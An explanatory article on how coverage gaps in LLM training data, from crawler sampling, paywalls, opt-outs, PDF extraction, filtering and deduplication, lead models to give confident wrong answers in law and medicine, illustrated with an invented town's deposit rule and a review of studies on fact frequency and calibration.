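# How Gaps in Training Data Lead to Confident Errors in Law, Medicine and Other Specialist Fields

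## What coverage gaps and confident errors are

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people now ask them questions about law, medicine and history that they would once have taken to a professional or a library. The answers are usually good on well-documented subjects but less reliable on a town by-law or a rare disease, and readers often can't tell from the wording that an answer is wrong.

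A coverage gap is material that a field relies on but that is absent from or scarce in a model's training data. A confident error is a wrong answer given without a warning, or with confidence well above the chance that it is right. Confident errors probably often occur because the relevant source was missing from the training data and the model made something up. But other causes can produce the same wrong answer, and a user has no way to tell which one did.

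### Where a model's facts come from

Training starts with a corpus, a very large collection of text. GPT-6 Astra learned from more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The text came from web crawls, public datasets and partner organisations, and also included material that people or other AI models wrote for training.

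During training, the model sees a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that the token that actually followed becomes slightly more probable next time. The model learns facts through these adjustments; no one enters them directly. If thousands of pages contain some version of "the landlord must return the deposit within 30 days", the adjustments make "30" the likely token after "within" in such a sentence. A model's stored knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone.

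Models learn rare facts poorly under this procedure. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that a fact's average effect on the weights is proportional to how often it appears, and that later updates from common material can overwrite it. "Long-tail knowledge" usually means facts that appear in very few documents, though researchers have not settled on one definition. Badhe and colleagues' examples include local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts.

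After this process, a model can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. This training also affects whether the model expresses uncertainty when it lacks an answer, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most mainstream evaluations reward guessing over expressing uncertainty. Some products also add retrieval, which fetches documents when a question comes in and includes them in the model's input. Without retrieval, the model relies on its weights alone.

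### Five histories of one wrong answer

In an invented town, Port Ellery, an ordinance gives landlords 21 days to return a tenant's deposit. The limit in the rest of the state is 30 days. A Port Ellery tenant asks a chatbot without retrieval how long the landlord has, and it answers "30 days" without hedging.

The ordinance may never have been in the training data, perhaps because the town keeps its code on paper or behind a login, where no crawler reached it. The model was trained on a lot of text about deposits elsewhere, so it produces the number that usually appears in such text.

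Or the ordinance appeared once or twice, say on the town's website and in a single forum post, which was too little to outweigh all those 30s. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves a result about arbitrary facts, meaning facts whose truth nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. Port Ellery's choice of 21 days rather than 20 is one example. Under certain conditions, a model that has learned to predict well and has had no post-training will produce falsehoods about such facts at a rate close to the share of them that occur exactly once in the corpus.

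A third possibility is that the corpus held only commentary. It included a local law firm's blog, which told readers that landlords in the area have "about a month", but not the ordinance itself. The model learned the blog's simplified version of the rule. Anyone who searched the corpus for Port Ellery and deposits would find pages on the subject and might wrongly conclude that coverage was fine.

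The corpus may also have held an older version of the rule. The limit in Port Ellery was 30 days until this spring, and every copy the crawler collected was correct when it was posted. A recent cut-off date does not solve this problem. OpenAI says the crawling period for GPT-6 Astra ran from about March 2013 to May 2026, so the training data could include a newly amended rule along with thirteen years of copies of the old one.

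Last, the model may have learned the rule and failed to recall it. The ordinance was in the corpus in many copies. Given the ordinance's own wording up to the number, the model fills in 21; asked in a tenant's words, it answers 30. This is the only one of the five that is not a coverage problem, and adding the ordinance to the next corpus might change nothing. (A model that recalls the 21 days and then miscounts the calendar has made an error of reasoning, which is different again.)

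Models often fail to recall facts they have stored, so a wrong answer alone doesn't establish a coverage gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the Wikipedia passage when given the text leading up to the fact. It tested recall by asking ordinary questions without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could work through intermediate steps before answering, the failures fell to 11–12%.

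Some of that gap comes from how storage and recall were measured. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded once in either of two tasks, but it counted as recalled only if the model passed four questions, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. The sample matters more, because Wikipedia is about the best-covered text there is, and a storage rate of 95% there is very little evidence of the rate for municipal ordinances.

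In the same experiment, Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the former and 99.5% of the latter. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. So a fact that appears only a few times in the training data may well be in the weights even when the model can't recall it. If that holds beyond Wikipedia, "there once or twice" and "learned but not recalled" are harder to separate than the earlier example suggests.

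An outsider can partly tell which history lies behind an error. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose asking the same question in about ten different wordings that add no hints. If any wording brings out the right answer, they treat the knowledge as accessible. If none does, the knowledge is probably absent or out of reach, and the test cannot distinguish the two. More wordings can only move a question from the second group to the first, so the count of inaccessible facts is an upper limit. The test is also weaker for a question like the tenant's, because deposit deadlines take only a few plausible values and a model could hit 21 once in ten tries by guessing.

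The alternative is to search training corpora, as *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) did. It traced models' false statements back to large, widely used corpora and sorted them by whether the corpora contained the correct fact, an incorrect or out-of-context one, or neither. When models gave US senators the wrong university, the correct information was often in the data. The names of nonexistent software packages that models recommended often appeared there too. This method comes closest to separating the five histories, but finding the correct fact in a corpus does not show whether it was too rare to learn or was learned but not recalled.

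If the model is given the ordinance, it will probably answer 21 days, whichever of the five histories applies. Retrieval therefore helps the tenant, but its success does not show which history led to the original error.

### What makes an error confident

A model's false statements are usually called hallucinations, a term that broadly means plausible statements that are false or have no source, but researchers use it inconsistently. Ravichander and colleagues count any claim that conflicts with established knowledge, and in summarising tasks they count even a true statement if the supplied text does not support it. Kim and colleagues want to restrict the term to confident wrong answers. Only 35% of the 91 papers they examined with "hallucination" in the title defined it that way. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed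 uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

If the chatbot had told the tenant, "I'm not sure, but it may be 30 days," some studies would score the answer as a hallucination and others would not, so their error rates may not be comparable. The hedge matters a great deal to the tenant because it is a reason to look up the rule. When a model lacks the rule, it is better still for it to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know.

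A model's confidence in a wrong answer also does not show whether the error comes from a coverage gap. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorted the errors of three small open models by whether the model could otherwise produce the correct answer and whether its certainty was high or low. All four combinations occurred. Errors made with high certainty when the model could have answered correctly appeared in 9% to 43% of cases across the settings tested.

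To say that a model is too confident, one needs a measure. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the intuition: out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

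$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers and $M$ the number of bins. $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $|B_m|$ is how many there are. The term $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about local housing law, each with 90% confidence, and gets 60 right. All the answers fall in one bin, so

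$$\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{100}{100}\,|0.60-0.90|=0.30,$$

a gap of 30 points.

A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. One that claimed 60% confidence on those same questions and got 60 right would have an ECE of zero. Averaging can also hide overconfidence on a thinly covered subject. If the original model also answered 900 questions on well-covered subjects with 90% confidence and got 840 right, it would have 900 right out of 1,000. The bin's accuracy would be 90% and the ECE would be zero, even though the 30-point gap on local law remained. A model's overall calibration score is therefore weak evidence of its calibration on a thinly covered subject.

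A model's confidence can be measured in different ways. Guo and colleagues studied classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels and attach a probability to the choice. For a chatbot, researchers may use the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, ask it for a percentage, or ask the question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. These methods can give different figures, so a calibration result depends on the method used.

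### Why the causal claim is hard to test

The obvious way to check whether a missing document caused an error is to search the training data for it, but outsiders cannot do this for the leading commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average score for properties of training data was 15%, the lowest of any area. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero. They did not adequately disclose the size of the data or its mix of languages and subjects, gave no outside party access, and did not describe the data well enough for anyone to reproduce it. Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as one reason companies don't disclose more, but lawsuits cannot be the whole reason, since IBM received full marks in the same area.

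The EU's AI Act has since required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. But the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for a minimal baseline of information, and the corpus stays private. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 further models that appear to need one but lack it. The graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly get a C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness, while some small open developers get an A. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled, and that most cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web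 pages, without giving the version.

This is almost no help with the tenant's question. OpenAI names "legal and government resources" among the kinds of site it crawled for GPT-6 Astra, but these may or may not include Port Ellery's code. Text behind a paywall could also have been in a model's training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a crawler that respects paywalls and passwords, but it also lists licensed data, private datasets and physical texts that the company acquired, any of which could have included a subscription-only treatise.

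Most studies use a stand-in for coverage. Some use the number of times courts have cited a case, or the population of a place. Others count the documents that mention a fact in an open corpus, on the assumption that commercial corpora are similar. Calderon and colleagues used page views. These are reasonable guesses, but they are all correlated with other factors. Much-cited cases tend to be important and explained in textbooks, and populous states may have more complicated law than small ones. Document counts are the closest to a direct measure of coverage, but they describe a corpus that the commercial model may not have used.

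A clean test would be to train two models on corpora that are identical except that only one includes the ordinance, and then ask both models the tenant's question. Researchers can do this with small open models, but only the developer could do it for a model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens.

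## How specialist material goes missing from training data

Before a web page can become training data, a crawler has to find and fetch it, software has to extract its text, and the text has to pass the developer's filters. Specialist documents can be lost at any of these steps. Many never reach the first step because they exist only on paper or in a database that charges for access.

### Common Crawl and its sample of the web

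Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit, has copied pages from the public web since 2008 and gives the copies away. At least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its archive, according to its *About* page. The leading developers also run their own crawlers, but outsiders know much less about how those choose pages than about how Common Crawl does.

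One monthly Common Crawl archive contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The organisation's main crawl engineer told Baack, in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), that the archive holds a "very, very small" share of the web, though people often claim it holds all of it.

Common Crawl chooses pages largely by how well linked their sites are. Its measure is harmonic centrality, which for a domain $x$ is

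$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)},$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links one must follow to get from domain $y$ to domain $x$. If 20 sites link to a town's website and another 300 link to those 20, the 20 add 20 points to the town's score and the 300, being two links away, add 150. The score affects whether the crawler visits a site at all and how many of its pages it takes. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that it does not generally archive any website whole.

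Common Crawl does include small sites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorted its domains by a related measure of how well linked they are. In August 2026 the two least-linked groups, which include small businesses and a Zurich city council, held 99% of domains and about 70% of the pages with a reasonable amount of text. But the median site in these groups had only 9 to 28 pages, depending on the sample. Port Ellery's home page and a few council notices would therefore have a decent chance of inclusion, but a municipal code spread over 900 web pages would probably be included only in part.

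How much a crawl misses is hard to measure, since nobody has a full list of what it could have fetched. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, found a way around this for German university sites, which a separate project crawled twice a year from 2013 to 2021. Suppose each crawl catches a random share $c$ of the available addresses, and a share $\alpha$ of addresses survives from one year to the next. Then two crawls $t$ years apart should have in common a share

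$$f(t)=c\,\alpha^{t}$$

of their addresses. The data fitted $c=0.46$ and $\alpha=0.73$. So crawls a year apart shared about 34% of their addresses, and extending the curve back to $t=0$ gives the share that a single crawl caught, 46%.

That figure probably overstates the coverage of obscure pages. A crawler that keeps returning to the same well-linked pages produces more overlap between crawls than a random one, which makes its coverage look better than it is. A follow-up study, summarised by Common Crawl (2026), found that the simple model failed for both the German crawls and Common Crawl, and that a better model needed a persistent core of addresses and a changing shell around it. But developers usually combine many crawls, so a page that one crawl missed may turn up in another.

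Common Crawl's software detects pages that rarely change and fetches them less and less often. This makes sense for a crawler with limited capacity, but an ordinance can easily go unchanged for ten years, and a developer who used only recent crawls might miss it. If the council then amended the ordinance, the old text could remain the archive's latest copy for some time.

### Paywalls and opt-outs

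A site's owner can use a small file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay out of parts of the site. The request can apply to all crawlers or to particular ones, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Crawlers can ignore the file because it isn't a technical barrier like a paywall or login page. However, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it.

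Paywalls don't always keep articles out of training data. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archive held millions of news articles that readers normally have to pay for. Common Crawl's director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), writing that its crawler does not log in to websites, go behind paywalls or use any method to evade access restrictions.

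Some paywalls block crawlers more effectively than others. Many news sites send the whole article to the browser, then run a script that hides it from non-subscribers. A crawler that saves the page without running the script gets the full text. Legal databases such as Westlaw and clinical references such as UpToDate generally check for a subscription before sending the protected text, so a crawler without an account can't save it. A study of news paywalls is therefore weak evidence about whether a model was trained on a legal treatise.

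*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of opt-outs, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It audited 14,000 web domains behind three open training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens from sites whose robots.txt fully barred at least one AI or archive crawler rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. Terms of service restricted even more, about 45% of C4, though most crawlers ignore such terms in practice.

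When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most-visited websites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked CCBot. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% fully blocked GPTBot. These are shares of sites, not tokens, so they can't be compared with the 2024 numbers to find a trend. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also followed the same files over time and found that blocking of GPTBot had grown since OpenAI announced the crawler in 2023.

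Neither study shows that the restricted text is missing from models. Longpre and colleagues counted text that was already in the corpora, and C4 dates from a crawl in April 2019. An opt-out mainly excludes what a site publishes afterwards. News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) says that some publishers' old pages are still in the archive more than two and a half years after they asked for removal. Skrenta says that Common Crawl can't edit archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools.

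Opt-outs are also concentrated in news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2% of the news outlets they checked blocked GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites. In one experiment, models trained without opted-out sites had almost as much general knowledge as models trained with them. For law and medicine, robots.txt is probably a smaller cause of coverage gaps than subscriptions and lack of digitisation.

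### What extraction and filtering remove

A file may yield no text even if a crawler is free to fetch it. A scanned judgment is an image, so extracting its text requires character recognition. Common Crawl also cuts off large files, at 1 MiB until March 2025 and at 5 MiB since then. A PDF normally keeps its index at the end of the file, so a long municipal code can become unreadable when a crawler saves only the beginning.

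PDFs matter more for law than for most subjects. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classified the documents in two large French corpora, one of web pages and one of PDFs. Law and government made up 2.3% of the web pages and 16.5% of the PDFs. When the two corpora were combined, PDFs were only about 7% of all documents but 35% of those on law and government. A developer who trained only on the web pages would therefore lose about a third of the legal and government documents and hardly notice the difference in total size.

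Huang and colleagues then sorted the medical documents by type. The table shows six of their fifteen categories.

| Type of medical text | Share of medical web pages | Share of medical PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, policy and programmes | 21.9% | 29.9% |
| Patient education and lifestyle | 19.9% | 8.7% |
| Commercial and promotional | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Wellness, supplements and alternative medicine | 7.4% | 1.6% |
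| Clinical guidelines and pathways | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Drugs, trials and regulation | 3.0% | 3.2% |

On the ordinary web, there were more than four promotional pages for every clinical guideline. This ratio is uncertain because the program that sorted the documents found only 54% of the guidelines in its test set. The data cover only French, but a similar imbalance is plausible in other languages. A corpus can therefore contain millions of medical pages but relatively little clinical guidance for doctors.

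Developers then filter what they have collected. Baack describes the usual steps as language detection, simple rules, "quality" classifiers and the removal of duplicates. Most of the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl keep only English, which removes most of the world's law in its original wording. One common rule keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. This removes navigation menus, but it would also remove the rows of a dosage table or a schedule of court fees.

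Quality classifiers score pages by how closely they resemble a chosen set of examples. For Pile-CC, a widely used version of Common Crawl, the research group EleutherAI kept pages similar to those linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Specialist documents such as zoning codes probably score poorly on this test. A newer, popular method scores pages for educational value, but Huang and colleagues object that this favours lay explanations, which dilute specialist vocabulary. When they instead selected French pages for the density of medical terms, the resulting models did better on medical tasks. Those models label and classify text rather than write it, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

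Removing duplicates can also remove specialist material, and this loss is harder to see. Towns often copy their ordinances from each other or adopt a standard text. If Port Ellery's deposit rule differs from those of forty other towns only in the number of days, a near-duplicate filter may discard it because the difference is so small. The training data would then lack Port Ellery's number of days, the one detail that made the document worth including.

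### Who holds the sources of law and medicine

American court opinions are not under copyright, but for most of the country's history they appeared in bound volumes, and the companies behind Westlaw and Lexis built the searchable versions. Harvard's Caselaw Access Project has since scanned about 40 million printed pages and put some 6.7 million decisions online. CourtListener, from the nonprofit Free Law Project, adds newer opinions and filings. Appeal courts are covered much better than trial courts, many of whose rulings never appear in any published series. Outside the United States, access varies by country. Britain's National Archives publish judgments on a free portal but require a separate licence for bulk computational analysis.

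The text of a statute is usually free on a government website. Annotated codes, which add editors' notes on the cases that have applied, narrowed or struck down each statute's provisions, are harder to get because commercial publishers sell most of them. A model can therefore learn the words of a law but miss the decision that made part of it unenforceable, unless it has also learned the decision and can connect the two.

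PubMed, the main American index of the biomedical literature, lists about 40 million publications. Its free full-text archive, PubMed Central, holds more than 10 million, or roughly a quarter. The share that anyone can read is higher, because journals and universities also post free copies. For most of the rest, a crawler can get the title and often the abstract, but not the full text. Some medical guidelines are open to all, but the widely used American cancer guidelines from the NCCN require a free account, which blocks a crawler as much as a paid one would.

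Developers can also often download free collections in bulk instead of relying on a crawler to sample them. EleutherAI did this for The Pile, which includes Pile-CC, by adding court opinions from CourtListener and articles from PubMed Central. So the gap between open and closed sources may be wider in a corpus than on the web.

### How closed material gets in anyway

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which ChatGPT gave the first paragraph of an article to a user who said the paywall had kept them out. The paragraph may have come from the newspaper's own site or from one of the many pages that quoted it. Parts of specialist texts also become public through copies, such as when a lecturer posts a chapter for students or a lawyer pastes a passage from a treatise into a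 public court filing.

Some publishers sell AI companies access to their articles. Sadeddine and colleagues put OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, at about $250 million over five years. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that several newspapers, including the Journal, The Times and Le Monde, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, so the same article can be in one company's training data and missing from a competitor's. Sadeddine and colleagues think such deals are unrealistic for small newspapers and government agencies, so licences are unlikely to help Port Ellery much.

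Developers can also get text from printed books. Court records in a copyright case brought by authors show that Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had earlier downloaded millions more from pirate libraries. But lawyers and doctors tend to get rid of a book when a new edition replaces it, so second-hand copies in their fields are probably often out of date.

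When a source is closed, the most common substitute is someone else's account of it, such as the law firm's blog in the Port Ellery example or a hospital leaflet based on a guideline. AI may be writing a growing share of these accounts. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, 24% of the pages in Common Crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, with higher rates on sites that few others link to than on prominent ones. If a model that lacks the Port Ellery ordinance writes "30 days" on a landlord's blog, a later crawl can collect the post, which then looks like evidence for the wrong figure.

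Closed sources are also mentioned in open text that contains almost none of their content. Library catalogues list treatises, articles cite each other, and court opinions refer to sections of codes that they don't quote. A model can learn from these mentions that a source exists, what it is called and what it is about. Suppose three forum users tell tenants to check section 8-14 of the Port Ellery code for a deadline, but none of them says what the section requires. A model trained on those posts could give a tenant the right section number and still get the deadline wrong.

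## How the amount of training text affects what a model knows

If gaps in training data cause errors, a model should do better on facts that appear in many of its training documents than on facts that appear in few. Researchers have tested this on open models with public training data and found a strong relationship on average. But the relationship depends heavily on the model's size, and it doesn't reliably predict whether a model knows any one fact.

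### Counting the documents that contain a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe a widely used way to count the training documents relevant to a question in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For example, the documents relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?", whose answer is Florence, are those that mention both Dante and Florence. They identified these documents by running an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of training text. An entity linker is a program that finds names and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person.

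The method is crude, since a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third contained the full answer, and another 27% contained something useful. Counting pages about only one of the two names worked less well. When fewer than five documents mentioned both names, that count had no correlation with accuracy. By the same logic, a model could be trained on thousands of pages about Port Ellery and still get its deposit rule wrong.

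The largest open model Kandpal and colleagues tested was BLOOM-176B, from 2022, which has 176 billion parameters (learned weights). It answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when the training data contained around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained 10,000. Newer models score much higher, so these percentages are mostly of historical interest. The researchers also excluded every question with no matching documents, assuming that the linker had missed the relevant ones, so their curves leave out facts that the corpus lacked entirely.

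Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, did test such facts. They took about 14,000 questions from two sets and searched for the answers in FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of 97 million educational web pages. They then asked the questions of nanochat, a family of small models trained only on that corpus. When the search found no page with the answer, a model with 1.9 billion parameters was right 0.8% of the time on one set and 1.5% on the other. When the search did find a page, it was right about 20% and 11% of the time. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found on more than 50 pages as for those found on one to five. However, the answers to these questions are much harder to guess than a deposit deadline.

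### What correlation and retraining can show

A correlation between document counts and accuracy does not prove that more text would help, because questions about rare facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues looked at how people did on the same questions when given the background text, and found that they did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This makes it less likely that the questions about rare facts were badly worded or confusing, but some other difference between rare and common facts could still explain the correlation. The same problem applies to any comparison of a model's accuracy on different states' laws.

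Kandpal and colleagues ran a stronger test by retraining a model on a changed corpus. They grouped questions by their number of relevant documents, picked 100 from each group, and deleted all the documents relevant to those questions from C4, which removed about 30% of the corpus. They then trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on the full corpus and one on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, since both did badly.

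This is good but imperfect evidence that the deleted documents had been supplying the answers. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general, and the researchers did not report how it did on questions whose documents were kept. They also removed text about well-covered facts, whereas closing a coverage gap would mean adding text about obscure ones, and the results don't show how many extra documents that would take.

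Most studies of commercial models have to count documents in a corpus other than the model's own training data. Kandpal and colleagues found that five open corpora agreed closely on which trivia facts were rare, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. A substitute corpus is therefore probably adequate for trivia, but nobody has shown that corpora agree this well on municipal codes. The close agreement on trivia also implies that a developer who adds another general web corpus will mostly get more copies of the same facts.

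### Averages and single facts

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported one of the highest correlations between how often a fact appears in training text and how well a model recalls it. They studied OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They tested it on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages and counted the documents in its training corpus that contained both halves of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris". The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was weak at the earliest checkpoints, reached 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens of training, and was 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion.

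That 0.93 can only describe groups of facts, because a single fact is either recalled or not. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual facts, by assuming that the model knows every fact above a certain frequency and none below it. They chose the best cut-off for each language and presented the results as strong. But in a version of the test that left out facts worded identically in several languages, this rule was right for 751 of 914 English facts, compared with 747 for assuming that the model knew everything. In Arabic, it was right for 988 of 1,197 facts, compared with 987 for assuming that the model knew nothing. The rule helped most in Spanish, where it was right for 546 of 933 facts, compared with 497 for the better of those two assumptions.

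One reason for this is that nearly all the English facts were common and nearly all the Arabic ones were rare, so the cut-off separated few facts within either language. Another is that the model could recall some facts in a language where they rarely appeared. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. Many of these cases were about continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so some may have been lucky guesses. Liu and colleagues add that finding out when each way of learning a fact works best would require controlled changes to the corpus, which they did not make.

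### Larger models need fewer documents

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of model size and coverage together. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then used an automated service to check whether the references existed and matched the topic. For each topic they looked up the number of works in OpenAlex, an open index of research, as a stand-in for its coverage in training data. Using 16 open models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

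$$\text{quality}=\sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Quality runs from 0 to 1, $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in quality. Model size alone explains 42%, and coverage adds 18%.

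According to the formula, making a model ten times larger makes up for a roughly 1,600-fold drop in the number of works on a topic ($10^{1.48/0.46}$). This may well understate the effect of coverage, since the number of indexed works is only a rough guide to the number of training documents, and noise in a measure tends to shrink its estimated effect.

Even the largest models had trouble with obscure topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million indexed works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, though the rounded coefficients above give a figure closer to 33 trillion. Part of the difference in scores comes from the task, because a model asked for ten papers on climate change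 can choose from more than a million, while ten papers on rural dropout would be almost a third of the literature.

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion ($10^{18}$) parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in its training data. Calderon and colleagues later reported results for Gemini 3 Pro on obscure Wikipedia facts which suggest that this estimate was far too pessimistic, because developers have improved models in ways other than making them larger.

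Small models can also fail to learn facts that appear many times in their training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and varied the share of biographies. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies at a 30% share, but about 80% of their details at 40%. At a 20% share, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

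The researchers' explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses that capacity for whatever most reduces prediction errors. If biographies are a small part of the mix, learning general patterns in web text reduces errors more than learning the biographies does. The share of biographies needed falls as models get larger, so the 30% and 40% figures don't apply to commercial models. The experiment suggests that a large model might gain from a specialist source even if a small one gains nothing.

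### Training without sites that opt out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how opt-outs affect model performance in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They started with FineWeb-Edu and removed every document from sites that, as of January 2025, barred any of about a dozen AI crawlers. This removed 8% of the tokens. They call the resulting difference in performance the data compliance gap. *Apertus* (2025) describes similar filtering for a publicly released model, with larger losses in English than in other languages.

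Fan and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The first used the full corpus and the second used the filtered corpus. For the third, they also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, which cut the filtered corpus by about another 4%. The table shows each model's average score on ten general tests, in per cent, and two of the individual scores.

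| Training data | Average of ten tests | MMLU | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 42.5 | 32.0 | 52.2 |
| Without sites that opt out | 42.8 | 32.0 | 57.5 |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6 | 31.8 | 55.2 |

The averages are nearly the same. The filtered model's small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The full-corpus model was slightly ahead on the other nine tests, by 41.4 to 41.1. MMLU is the most relevant test here because it includes professional law and medicine. However, each question has four choices, so guessing would score 25%, and models that score 32% have little specialist knowledge to lose.

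On a separate set of factual tests, the filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on false statements written to fool a model. But removing the news publishers did not hurt performance on political claims or facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues think this is because other sites had republished the news or reported the same facts. Passages matching New York Times articles appeared in 0.35% of documents in the full corpus and still appeared in 0.27% after filtering.

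For medicine, they instead took a model already trained on the filtered corpus and continued its training, either on the same kind of text or with documents from one group of opted-out sites added back. They did this with a model trained on 90 billion tokens and again with one trained on 1.6 trillion. The table shows each model's scores on two medical tests and the total number of tokens it had been trained on by the end of its training.

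| Total training | Opted-out text added back | PubMedQA | Health and science claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | None | 57.4 | 41.5 |
| 100 billion tokens | Medical | 57.0 | 42.1 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | None | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | News | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | Maths and science | 61.6 | 45.6 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | Medical | 63.0 | 46.9 |

The medical text made almost no difference in the shorter run, but in the longer one it raised the scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points, more than the other additions did. The longer run also included about ten times as much of the added text, so it's unclear whether the gain came from the longer training or the extra medical documents.

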